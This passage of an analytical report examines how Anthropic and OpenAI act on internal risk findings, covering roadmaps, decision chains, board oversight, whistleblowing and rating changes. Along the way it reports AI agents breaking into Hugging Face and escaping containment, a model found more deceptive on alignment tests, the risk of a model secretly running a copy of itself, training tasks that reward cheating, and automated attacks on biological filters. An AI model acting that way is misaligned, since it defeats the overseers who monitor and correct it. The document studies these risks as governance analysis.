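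The public Roadmap lists a target date for each goal but no owner. Anthropic removes some details from the public version and gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the LTBT. The table combines the current Roadmap with Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the goals it has completed, changed or dropped.

| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
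| Begin one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Reported met on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| Study what extreme security would require | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a particular set of model weights | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" in full |
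| Make checks on Claude's alignment more systematic | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Find ways past the biological and chemical filters as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep and analyse central records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |
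| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | New |
| Propose ways to target the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | New |

The two goals that Anthropic reported meeting in April were first steps. It had to choose some projects and write a report, and it had been "highly confident" of doing both. Meeting them is little evidence of whether the company can meet harder goals.

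Anthropic's goal of outdoing outside testers is better evidence. The company was only moderately confident of meeting it, because doing so required new research. It built an automated system and compared it with people who had tried to get past its biological weapons filters for rewards. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It took one or two days, while the reward programmes took weeks or months. Anthropic graded the results itself, and a system could beat the best submission on each question without finding every weakness that hundreds of people could find. Still, the goal had a clear test, and the company met it almost three months early.

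On 5 May, ten days before the study of extreme security was due, Anthropic postponed the deadline by four and a half months so that staff could work on the long list of security improvements, which it judged would reduce risk more. The final work put little effort into physical security, which had been part of the plan.

The alignment goal is the closest to a missed goal, although Anthropic calls it "retired". Some of the work succeeded. Anthropic says that evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, appears in all its recent system cards. But the company admitted testing its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against Claude's constitution, its public statement of how Claude should behave, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

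That may be a reasonable way to save effort, but the Roadmap now has no dated goal under alignment, two months after Anthropic raised its misalignment rating. The planned central records should help staff notice a model behaving badly, and Anthropic is also working on alignment outside the Roadmap. Even so, one would expect a higher rating to lead to more goals in that area.

A section of the Roadmap dated February also has not been updated to match the August report. It still describes the risk of catastrophic sabotage as very low, so anyone who uses the Roadmap to decide what to work on would start from an old assessment.

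The timing is also a problem. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. But the automatic investigations and central records are due on 1 January, which leaves little or no margin if its systems reach that point in January, and the long list of security improvements isn't due until July.

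### Are public goals strong enough?

Anthropic says the Roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complained that the policy's supposed commitments weren't commitments either. On his reading, Anthropic could keep every promise in the new policy and still have almost no meaningful limits on its decisions to release models.

Anthropic says that publishing its goals and openly grading its progress will put pressure on the company to meet them. Many of the goals require several departments to cooperate, and sometimes to put commercial priorities second, and a public target date gives them a reason to do so. Creating this pressure was also one of the original aims of responsible scaling policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post whose author helped METR develop the idea in 2023, lists creating urgency about safeguards as the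 first goal.

Anthropic cites its ASL-3 protections, which are measures against biological misuse and theft of model weights, as the precedent. It believes its policy helped staff coordinate to complete them. But the policy at the time, as Anthropic described it in 2024, required these protections once a model reached certain thresholds, so staff had a stronger reason to finish than the prospect of a poor grade. The precedent is therefore good evidence that binding requirements work, but much weaker evidence that public goals do.

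The Roadmap's first eight months are mixed evidence. Anthropic announced the delay to its security study in advance, kept the original wording online and admitted that its alignment work fell short. Readers could not have learned any of this if the goals had stayed private. But Anthropic grades itself, and can retire a goal after its deadline without calling it a failure. It also decided not to follow its data-retention report with a new public goal. It thought other internal processes would create enough pressure, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

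In its policy, Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them. This is hard to enforce, because a company that is behind on a goal can nearly always find something else worth prioritising. The commitment would be stronger if missing a deadline had a consequence. For instance, Anthropic could say that if its central records aren't ready by 1 January, it will restrict autonomous research by its models until the records are ready. It could still change its mind, but it would have to explain why the restriction was no longer necessary.

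### Mythos Preview: a warning without a plan

In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model seemed to be the best aligned it had released but posed a higher risk than any earlier model. The model was more capable and worked more independently, so the same bad tendencies could do more harm. Anthropic concluded that maintaining its safeguards would not be enough and that it had to accelerate its "progress on risk mitigations".

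The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors posed a significant danger with Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Three days later, it clarified that its warning about future risk covered only alignment failures like those it had seen in Mythos Preview.

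This is a clear argument for doing more, but it's incomplete as a recommendation because the sections on future work don't specify who should do what, or by when. Anthropic hoped to improve its assessments, extend its internal monitoring and reduce concerning behaviour during training, but an executive who agreed with all of this could still not know what to fund first.

The report contained enough detail to support a more specific recommendation. For instance, Anthropic checked its training environments for tasks that might reward cheating, but it had not measured how well the checks worked and knew they had missed some problems. A team could have proposed planting known faults in the environments and measuring how many the checks caught. Another good place to start would have been Anthropic's monitoring, which the company rated as only a weak protection against a model secretly keeping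 a copy of itself running on the company's systems. Even one such copy could have serious consequences.

Four weeks after the report, Anthropic moved staff from the study of extreme security to its list of security improvements. The April warning may have contributed to this decision, since the improvements would help protect training from tampering, including by models. But Anthropic doesn't mention the warning in its explanation, and may have made the same choice because it was worried about human attackers. In October, the target date for the improvements was still July 2027, so it shows no sign that the move sped them up.

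The change came after the warning, but the evidence doesn't show that the warning caused it. Anthropic may have made other changes in private. Its misalignment rating had risen by August anyway. Because the April report set no measurable targets, readers can't tell whether staff fell behind or did what leadership asked and found that it wasn't enough.

### Astra: which steps followed from the finding

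It is much easier to trace how OpenAI acted on its finding in August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. Since 2025, OpenAI had required safeguards during the development of any model at the critical level, whether or not it planned to release the model. When it announced the finding on 7 August, OpenAI listed the steps it was taking "accordingly". It paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, expanded its monitoring and arranged for outside organisations to test the model.

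Other events at the time could have led OpenAI to tighten security even if Astra had scored poorly on every hacking test. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI found more cases of agents escaping containment as it investigated.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI attributed its overall slowdown to both the break-in and the evidence about Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) is more specific about some of the steps.

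| Step | OpenAI's explanation | Link to the finding about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring all use of Astra with tools | Added once it found that Astra might be critical | Documented |
| Pausing Astra work that fell below the new security standard | Listed as a response to the finding | Documented |
| Limiting access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities | Care over its increased cyber capabilities | Documented |
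| Pausing some training for two weeks | Hardening its systems after the Hugging Face break-in | Partial at most |
| Holding back its largest training run until 28 August | Setting higher standards for safety and security | Mixed with the response to the break-in |

The monitoring rule is the best documented. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol, was trained or evaluated with tools. After 7 August it extended this requirement to all use of Astra with tools, including ordinary internal work. The extension applied only to Astra, so the break-in alone can't easily explain it.

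OpenAI also gave a reason for delaying Astra's release. In *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards over cyber risks*, Fiegerman (2026) quotes CEO Sam Altman as saying that the company needed "a little longer to do this safely" given the model's cyber capabilities. The two-week training pause covered some of Astra's training too, but in September OpenAI explained it as a response to the break-in, so that pause isn't proof that the risk assessment stopped development.

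These are OpenAI's own explanations, and a company might prefer people to think it was following its framework rather than reacting to an embarrassing incident. OpenAI's account is more believable because the company acknowledges that the incident was a large part of the reason.

Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI should have paused Astra sooner, after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI responded to the general worry by stressing that Astra wasn't involved. This only partly answers the worry, because a weakness in shared test systems can matter for every model that runs on them. But OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused some of Astra's training after the break-in, which was part of what Ladish wanted.

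The finding came too late for the kind of planning OpenAI had described in 2023, because Astra already existed. By the lead-time formula, any unfinished safeguard was already late, and pausing the affected work was one of the few options left. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It could move this quickly partly because it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February.

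### What a usable recommendation contains

Leadership needs a recommendation to include the action, an owner, a deadline, the cost, the amount of risk it removes, and what would reverse it. The Mythos Preview warning had a broad action but no owner or deadline. Anthropic's public Roadmap has actions and deadlines, but no named owners and little about costs.

OpenAI's monitoring procedure is better on the first three. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they don't need a meeting to decide what an uncertain alarm means. Each team could still wait for the others, so it would be safer to name one person who must act.

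OpenAI also quantifies part of the burden of its safeguards, which few companies do. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. The new security measures have also delayed research. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may wrongly interrupt users' long tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. If leaders learn about such drawbacks only after approving a safeguard, they will be under pressure to weaken it.

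The amount of risk removed is the hardest part to estimate. In tests with known methods of getting past safeguards, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. But the risk may not have fallen by as much, because attackers can retry. In ten independent attempts, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Other safeguards might still stop the attack, so the team has to estimate the combined effect of all the safeguards.

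A complete recommendation can still be short. With invented details, it might read:

"Move all training of the new model into isolated systems. The head of security is responsible and must finish by 1 April. This will delay training by three weeks. We estimate that the move will reduce the chance of the model reaching an outside network from 4% to 1%. If the move isn't complete by 1 April, training stops. We will relax the isolation if two rounds of outside testing show that the model can't exploit the ordinary systems."

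Leadership can now compare this with other options. If a 12-week pause would reduce the chance to 0.5%, the extra nine weeks would remove another half a percentage point of risk. That might not be worthwhile if the worst outcome is an embarrassing break-in, but it might be if the worst outcome is the theft of a model that could attack power grids.

A plan should state the conditions for relaxing a measure and for tightening it. If staff don't know when a temporary restriction will be relaxed, they may come to regard it as permanent and look for ways around it. A missed deadline may have no effect unless the plan says that the measure will then be tightened. In its 2023 scenario, OpenAI allowed development that would take the model to "critical" only after an outside audit had confirmed that the safeguards worked, provided it could find a qualified auditor. When it held back its largest training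 run in August 2026, it said only that it wanted more evidence of alignment first. It restarted the run ten days later, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Because it hadn't published a test for how much evidence would be enough, outsiders couldn't judge whether it had waited long enough.

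## Who decides, and how independent the risk team is

A risk team can recommend a pause but can't order one. At OpenAI the CEO or a delegate decides, and at Anthropic the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. Whether a warning changes their plans depends partly on who handles it before it reaches them, and on whether anyone can object if they reject it.

### OpenAI's chain in 2023

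OpenAI explained its approval process through the hypothetical model with a "high" persuasion rating. At that level, a model could be as persuasive as what OpenAI called a "country-wide change agent", and might dramatically affect elections. OpenAI would handle the finding in six steps:

1. The Preparedness team raises the model's rating to "high" in its monthly report and includes the evidence.
2. The chair of the SAG accepts the evidence. OpenAI now can't release the model until safeguards bring the risk down to "medium". It must also protect the model from theft, probably by foreign disinformation groups.
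3. The Preparedness team consults other teams and puts together a set of safeguards, and the SAG agrees to it.
4. The chair sends the plan to leadership for a final decision. Leadership and the board both receive all the documents.
5. Leadership accepts the rating and the plan, and the board does not overrule it.
6. The Preparedness team keeps testing the model with and without safeguards. An outside audit, if OpenAI can find a qualified auditor, confirms that the remaining risk is "medium", and OpenAI approves the release.

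Everyone in this scenario agrees. If they disagreed, the warning could stop at step 2, where the chair made any final decisions for the SAG, or at step 5. The CEO could also act without consulting the SAG, which OpenAI said could not "filibuster", or hold up a decision.

The CEO even made the final decision on the rating. When the chair forwarded a case to leadership, the proposed next steps could include a change to the scorecard, and leadership decided whether to make it. The framework required the CEO to hold back a model rated "high" until the safeguards were good enough, but the CEO could comply with it and still release the model by deciding that the evidence supported only "medium". OpenAI could have closed this gap by letting the SAG set the rating and requiring the CEO to ask the board for an exception.

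The board was the main check on the CEO, since it could reverse his decisions or impose different ones. It is unclear how freely the directors would have used this power. A month before OpenAI published the framework, the board had dismissed CEO Sam Altman, then agreed within days to take him back after most of the staff threatened to leave. That experience might have made directors hesitate to overrule Altman on a matter such as a model's persuasion score.

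The board would still have heard the warning, because the framework had the Preparedness team send the monthly report to the board. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which had the SAG review all reports and then send them to leadership and the board at the same time. The CEO couldn't keep the report from the directors in either version, but in the announcement's version the SAG reviewed it first. Leadership appointed the SAG's members and chair in consultation with the board. Members served one-year terms, so anyone who wanted another term had some reason to stay on good terms with the CEO.

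### What OpenAI changed in 2025

Under the 2025 framework, the persuasion finding would not go through this process, because OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers. Persuasion didn't fit the new criteria for severe harm. The company now deals with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

For the remaining risks, the SAG still advises, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The board now does this through its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees major model releases, according to OpenAI (2025). Altman was a member when OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent of management under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it authority to delay a launch.

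In other respects, OpenAI weakened what it had promised in writing:

| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | A Preparedness team, every month | No named team; reports accompany deployments |
| Who chooses the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| What the board receives | Appropriate documents, without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", and reports it requires |
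| What staff can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary, on request, of test results and the SAG's recommendation |

The change in what the board receives probably matters most, because directors can't ask for a report they don't know exists. OpenAI no longer promises to send its directors everything, though it may still do so.

OpenAI also clarified that the SAG, when it reviews safeguards, can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose alternatives. Leadership is now explicitly responsible for "accepting any residual risks", which makes it harder for a CEO to blame the SAG for a release that goes wrong.

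Neither version requires the SAG to pass on a minority opinion. In 2025, OpenAI promised to document the SAG's decision and reasoning. But if four members supported a release and three opposed it, the chair could still send leadership a single recommendation, and an executive would have no way to tell whether the group was unanimous or narrowly divided.

### Anthropic's chain

Anthropic has a shorter process for its Risk Reports. Its experts assess the risks and write a draft. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with this feedback, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with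 their decisions and the internal feedback.

Objections therefore accompany the report, which is an advantage over OpenAI's process. But Anthropic doesn't require the CEO or the RSO to answer them in writing. The policy also lists internal feedback, but not outsiders' comments, among the documents for the board and the LTBT, although the CEO and RSO receive both.

The directors also learn of the decision after it has been made, and Anthropic sets no waiting period in which they could object before the CEO and RSO act on it. This may make little difference for a report on models that are already public, but it would matter more for a decision to let a new model run large research projects by itself.

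Requiring two approvals protects against a reckless CEO only if the RSO is willing to refuse. The policy doesn't specify who appoints the RSO, for how long, or what happens if the RSO and CEO disagree. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan is senior enough to argue with the CEO and understands the models, but he also has to assess risks from research he helps lead.

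The RSO's other duties include approving decisions about individual models, checking that major contracts comply with the policy, making sure that safety work has enough resources, and interpreting the policy when its meaning is unclear. This last power is especially important because much depends on the meaning of words such as "significant".

### When the board and the Trust must approve

Anthropic requires explicit approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little marginal risk.

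This argument deserves extra suspicion because any developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody stops, however high the total risk becomes. It is also convenient for a company that wants to release a model. Anthropic therefore has to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

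Suppose, with invented numbers, that the industry's models together create a 3% chance of catastrophe over the next year, and that withdrawing Anthropic's models would reduce this only to 2.9%. If the CEO and RSO want to continue because Anthropic's contribution of 0.1 percentage points is small, they need approval from the board and the LTBT. If they want to continue because they believe the benefits of AI justify the full 3%, the rule doesn't apply and the two of them can approve the decision themselves, even though they are accepting at least as much risk.

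The policy also leaves questions of interpretation, such as whether marginal risk played a "major role", to the RSO, who is one of the two people whose authority the rule limits. Anthropic could remove this conflict of interest by letting the board or the LTBT decide, or by requiring their approval whenever the company judges industry-wide risk to be high.

OpenAI's framework also accounts for marginal risk by letting the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. But the framework doesn't require the board to approve the change first, so the CEO can make the decision and the directors would have to step in to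 reverse it.

| | OpenAI (2025 framework) | Anthropic (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The CEO or a delegate | The CEO and the RSO |
| Who advises | The SAG, which leadership appoints | Internal experts and, usually, outsiders |
| What the board can do | Reverse a decision or impose another | Approve or reject a report that relies heavily on marginal risk |
| Who approves changes to the policy | Leadership, after the SAG's recommendation | The board, in consultation with the LTBT |
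| Whether internal criticism must reach the board | No | Yes |

OpenAI's risk policy gives its board a general right to reverse decisions. Anthropic's policy does not, though its directors presumably have the usual powers of a company's board, including dismissing the CEO. Anthropic's CEO can't change the risk policy without the board, while OpenAI's CEO can change that company's policy unless the board intervenes.

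The LTBT has influence beyond these approvals and its right to request outside reviews, because Anthropic designed it so that trustees with no financial stake in the company could eventually elect a majority of the board. Executives therefore have a reason to take the trustees' objections seriously even on decisions that don't require trustee approval.

### How warnings weaken on the way up

A warning can become less persuasive even if an organization's leaders receive every document. This happened in 2003, during the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers on the ground assessed the possible damage while Columbia was in orbit. The shuttle broke apart on its return, and all seven astronauts died.

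The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) analysed a slide from the engineers' briefing. The slide's title suggested that the test data were reassuring, because the method for predicting damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles had been conservative. The slide mentioned only near the bottom that the foam that hit the shuttle measured 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 for the largest piece in the tests. The tests were a very weak basis for any conclusion about foam 640 times that size. The investigators thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at risk.

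The warning weakened further when a manager who had heard the engineers' briefing summarised it aloud to the managers in charge of the mission. The manager told them that the engineers saw no threat to flight safety, but said much less about how uncertain the analysis was. Engineers had also wanted images of the wing, but managers did not pursue them. The investigators found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA would normally require proof that it was safe.

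A risk report can lose its warnings in the same way. Anthropic's April rating of Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models". An assistant shortening that for a busy director might keep "very low" and drop the comparison with previous models.

The more people summarise a finding in turn, the more likely a caveat is to be lost. If four people each independently have an 80% chance of keeping it, it has only a 41% chance of reaching the end. Sending everyone the full report helps, but few directors will find one crucial sentence in 186 pages.

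The company can reduce this problem by having the person who did the analysis write the summary and brief the decision-makers directly. The summary should start with the strongest reason to doubt the rating. In Columbia's case, it could have begun, "The foam was 640 times larger than the pieces in our tests, so we don't know whether the wing is safe." A manager who heard this would have had much more reason to ask for images.

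Investigators found that safety staff on NASA's shuttle programme depended on the programme for money. They recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for the schedule or costs. An AI company's risk team may face a similar conflict if its budget comes from an executive who also has to launch models on time.

### The three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often deal with this conflict by dividing responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. Applied to an AI company, they might look like this:

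| Line | Job | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Take risks in daily work and control them | Researchers, engineers and product teams |
| Second | Set rules, measure risk and challenge the first line | The risk team, the SAG or the RSO |
| Third | Check whether the other lines work, and tell the board | Internal audit |

A risk team belongs mainly in the second line, but it can end up doing first-line work. In OpenAI's persuasion scenario, the Preparedness team plans the safeguards and then tests whether they are good enough. The team knows the safeguards well, but it may also want its own plan to succeed, so the outside audit at the end is useful. Anthropic's RSO has a similar double role, since he both approves a model's release and oversees the rules for releasing it.

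Internal auditors work for the company but report to the board, usually to its audit committee, and stay independent of the executives whose work they examine. Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, proposed such a team in a 2023 paper later published as *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He argued that it could find ineffective risk practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

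The eleven months in which Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms show what such a team could add. An auditor could list every system on which people can use Claude and check that each safeguard in the latest Risk Report works on each system, without having to judge whether Claude could help to make a weapon. Specialists under pressure to test the next model are likely to postpone such tedious work. An auditor might still have missed the contractor platforms if nobody had included them in the list of systems.

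Schuett acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' skill. Capture is the most serious of these problems, because if the CEO can set the auditors' budget or fire them, they may be no more independent than the risk team. To prevent this, the board would have to control their pay, appointment and dismissal, and meet them without executives present.

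Neither company's framework describes a team like this. Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but doesn't say who conducts them or promise that the reviewers report to the board. About once a year it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but this review doesn't assess whether the outcomes were good. For example, a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had asked its staff to criticise a Risk Report without checking whether their criticisms were right.

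OpenAI plans regular outside audits of its security controls. These audits are closer to the third line but cover only part of the risk. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies had signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează* notes that the commitment isn't binding. An outside auditor can add independence, but probably won't be there every day to notice that a new platform has no filters.

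### Changes in OpenAI's safety staff

To challenge executives, a risk team needs a leader who has authority and stays long enough to use it. OpenAI's Preparedness team has changed leaders several times. Its first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in April 2025 and later became OpenAI's head of recruiting. OpenAI said it had consolidated governance of this work under its Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

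One argument for this reorganisation is that the SAG's members, who are leaders from across the company, may have more influence over a launch than the head of one team. But people with other jobs can't spend every day looking for dangers, and some members may lead the teams whose work the SAG reviews.

In December 2025, Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness at a salary of $555,000 plus shares, and warned that the job would be stressful. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the role in February 2026. The search suggests that OpenAI didn't think a committee was enough. It also shows that the company was willing to pay for the role, though a high salary doesn't give someone the power to stop a launch.

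David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major launches, resigned in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, overseen the reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. Explaining his resignation in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

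Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and improving safeguards as problems appear, which the company calls iterative deployment. He argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and careful planning. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* describes two changes he thought urgent. Companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and they need new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching before they build much more capable systems.

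OpenAI responded that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring.

Robinson had to produce a safety report for every launch, so he is well placed to describe the pace of work. His evidence is less useful for judging whether executives override the risk team, because the press accounts of his essay mention no case in which they rejected a finding or changed a report. He complains that OpenAI as a whole moves too quickly and has too little relevant experience. CursDeGuvernare reports that he never met a colleague there who had worked on keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. He may have missed a few in such a large company, but the observation is still telling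 because he worked on safety for years.

Hiring such people would help, but Columbia suggests it may not be enough. NASA had decades of experience keeping astronauts safe, yet its engineers' doubts didn't reach the people in charge. Robinson blamed culture more than a lack of rules. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* adds that he thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

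Some readers questioned Robinson's motives. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) describes calls for departing AI staff to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Robinson also acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his alone. These facts are relevant to how he presented his case, but they don't make his account of the pace less likely to be true.

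The best evidence against him is a Voice of Sikkim report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, five days before the essay appeared. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, reportedly said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. So a bad test result can still stop a launch at OpenAI. It is less clear whether one would in a calmer year, because the Hugging Face break-in had put the company under intense scrutiny and another incident would have been very damaging.

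### Channels for staff who disagree

Robinson took his concerns to the public after resigning. Staff who stay need a way to raise theirs without losing their jobs. At OpenAI, any employee can use the Raising Concerns Policy to report possible violations of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to take corrective action if they are correct.

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its risk policy under their own names or anonymously. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and an executive who doesn't report to the RSO. Anthropic must investigate promptly, document what it finds and protect the person from retaliation. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, it must tell the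 board promptly, and may also tell the public.

Including unsubstantiated reports is a sensible precaution, because if five people complain about the same safeguard and managers dismiss each complaint, the directors can still notice the pattern. Non-disparagement clauses forbid people to criticise a company, and Anthropic also promises not to use them to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

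The process has a gap for reports about the CEO. If a report concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic makes no such promise for reports about the CEO, even though the CEO approves Risk Reports jointly with the RSO. An employee who thought the CEO had ignored the policy might have to report this to an executive whose career depends on him. The simplest solution would be to let staff send any report straight to a board member or the LTBT.

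Staff also have to believe these channels are safe to use. At the start of October, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, objected that the company had disclosed too little. 爱范儿 reports that he accepted limits on what safety researchers may reveal, but thought it crucial to know what kind of information had justified such a drastic step.

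A company has to protect its secrets, and revealing more about the cases might expose them or harm the people involved. But if colleagues can't tell whether the three dismissed employees took trade secrets or shared a safety concern with the wrong person, some will keep quiet to be safe. OpenAI could reduce this effect by stating whether the cases involved safety concerns and asking its board's safety committee to review the dismissals.

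Even a well-protected channel is of limited use if it accepts only reports of broken rules. An Anthropic employee who believes that the misalignment risk is "high" when the company calls it "low" has no violation to report if everyone followed the procedure. The engineers who doubted Columbia's safety were in a similar position, because their managers had made an error of judgement. The Anthropic employee can still put the objection in the internal feedback on the Risk Report, which the board and the LTBT will receive.

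## How each report corrects the one before

An employee who thinks a published rating is too low may turn out to be right. A company that publishes a series of reports can check its earlier claims against what has happened since and admit which were wrong. It can also record where its safeguards fell short of how it had described them, and review the decisions it made between reports.

Anthropic planned for this in its first Risk Report in February. For each threat, it set out what it hoped to do next and included a heading for changes to its safeguards since the previous report. It promised that future reports would also cover its key decisions and its progress on safeguards. Under its policy, reports also cover missed Roadmap goals and, in general, lapses in its safeguards.

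Readers can already check whether Anthropic acted on some of its February intentions. For example, it hoped to find new ways of assessing automated research, and by August it had introduced CoBench.

A heading for changes works well for decisions that staff know they made, but less well for failures that nobody has noticed. The biggest correction in August concerned filters that had never run on some of Anthropic's platforms, so there had been no change to record.

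### February and August compared

A rating can rise because the danger has grown, for instance when a company starts using a more capable model. It can also rise because the company has learned about a danger that already existed, or has changed what it measures. The table lists these as changes in the world, in knowledge and in the yardstick.

| Threat | February rating | August rating | What changed |
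|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low | Mainly knowledge: incidents in cybersecurity tests made Anthropic less certain. The definition also narrowed |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence | World and knowledge: research sped up and the best tests saturated. Anthropic also reworded the threshold |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, later corrected to low | Low | Knowledge: Anthropic discovered that filters had been missing |
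| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Apparently still low | World and yardstick: models may now help more, but Anthropic reworded the threshold |

Accounts of the August ratings differ. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) lists two increases, for misalignment and known weapons, which implies that the rating for novel weapons did not change. It also describes the risk from automated research as unchanged at "low", but Anthropic rated that risk "very low" in February, so there seem to have been three increases. Clubic (2026), a French technology site, gives the new rating for known weapons as "low but not negligible".

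The increase in the risk rating for known weapons disappears once the February rating is corrected. Anthropic now thinks the risk was already low in February, when the filters were off, and it turned the filters on in April. Someone who compared only the two published ratings would conclude that the danger had grown, although the danger from known weapons had shrunk.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating for misalignment risk, and that senior staff disagreed about raising it. Some of the incidents behind the increase were Anthropic's own, which it disclosed on 30 July, after the report's coverage date. The next report should therefore not count them again as new evidence.

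The definition of this threat also changed. In February, it included innocent mistakes that a model might make in high-stakes settings. According to thezvi, Anthropic excluded them in August, so the rating rose even though it covered less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the February risk was 0.10%, including 0.03% from innocent mistakes, and that the August risk was 0.14% without them. The published figure would rise by 40%, but on the August definition the risk would have doubled, from 0.07% to 0.14%.

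### The reworded thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. The Next Web reports that by August it applied to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet meaningfully help well-resourced groups make such weapons. In August, it wrote that its models might significantly help relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold.

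| | Old wording: "significantly help" | New wording: "functionally substitute" |
|---|---|---|
| February models | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| August models | Possibly crossed | Not crossed |

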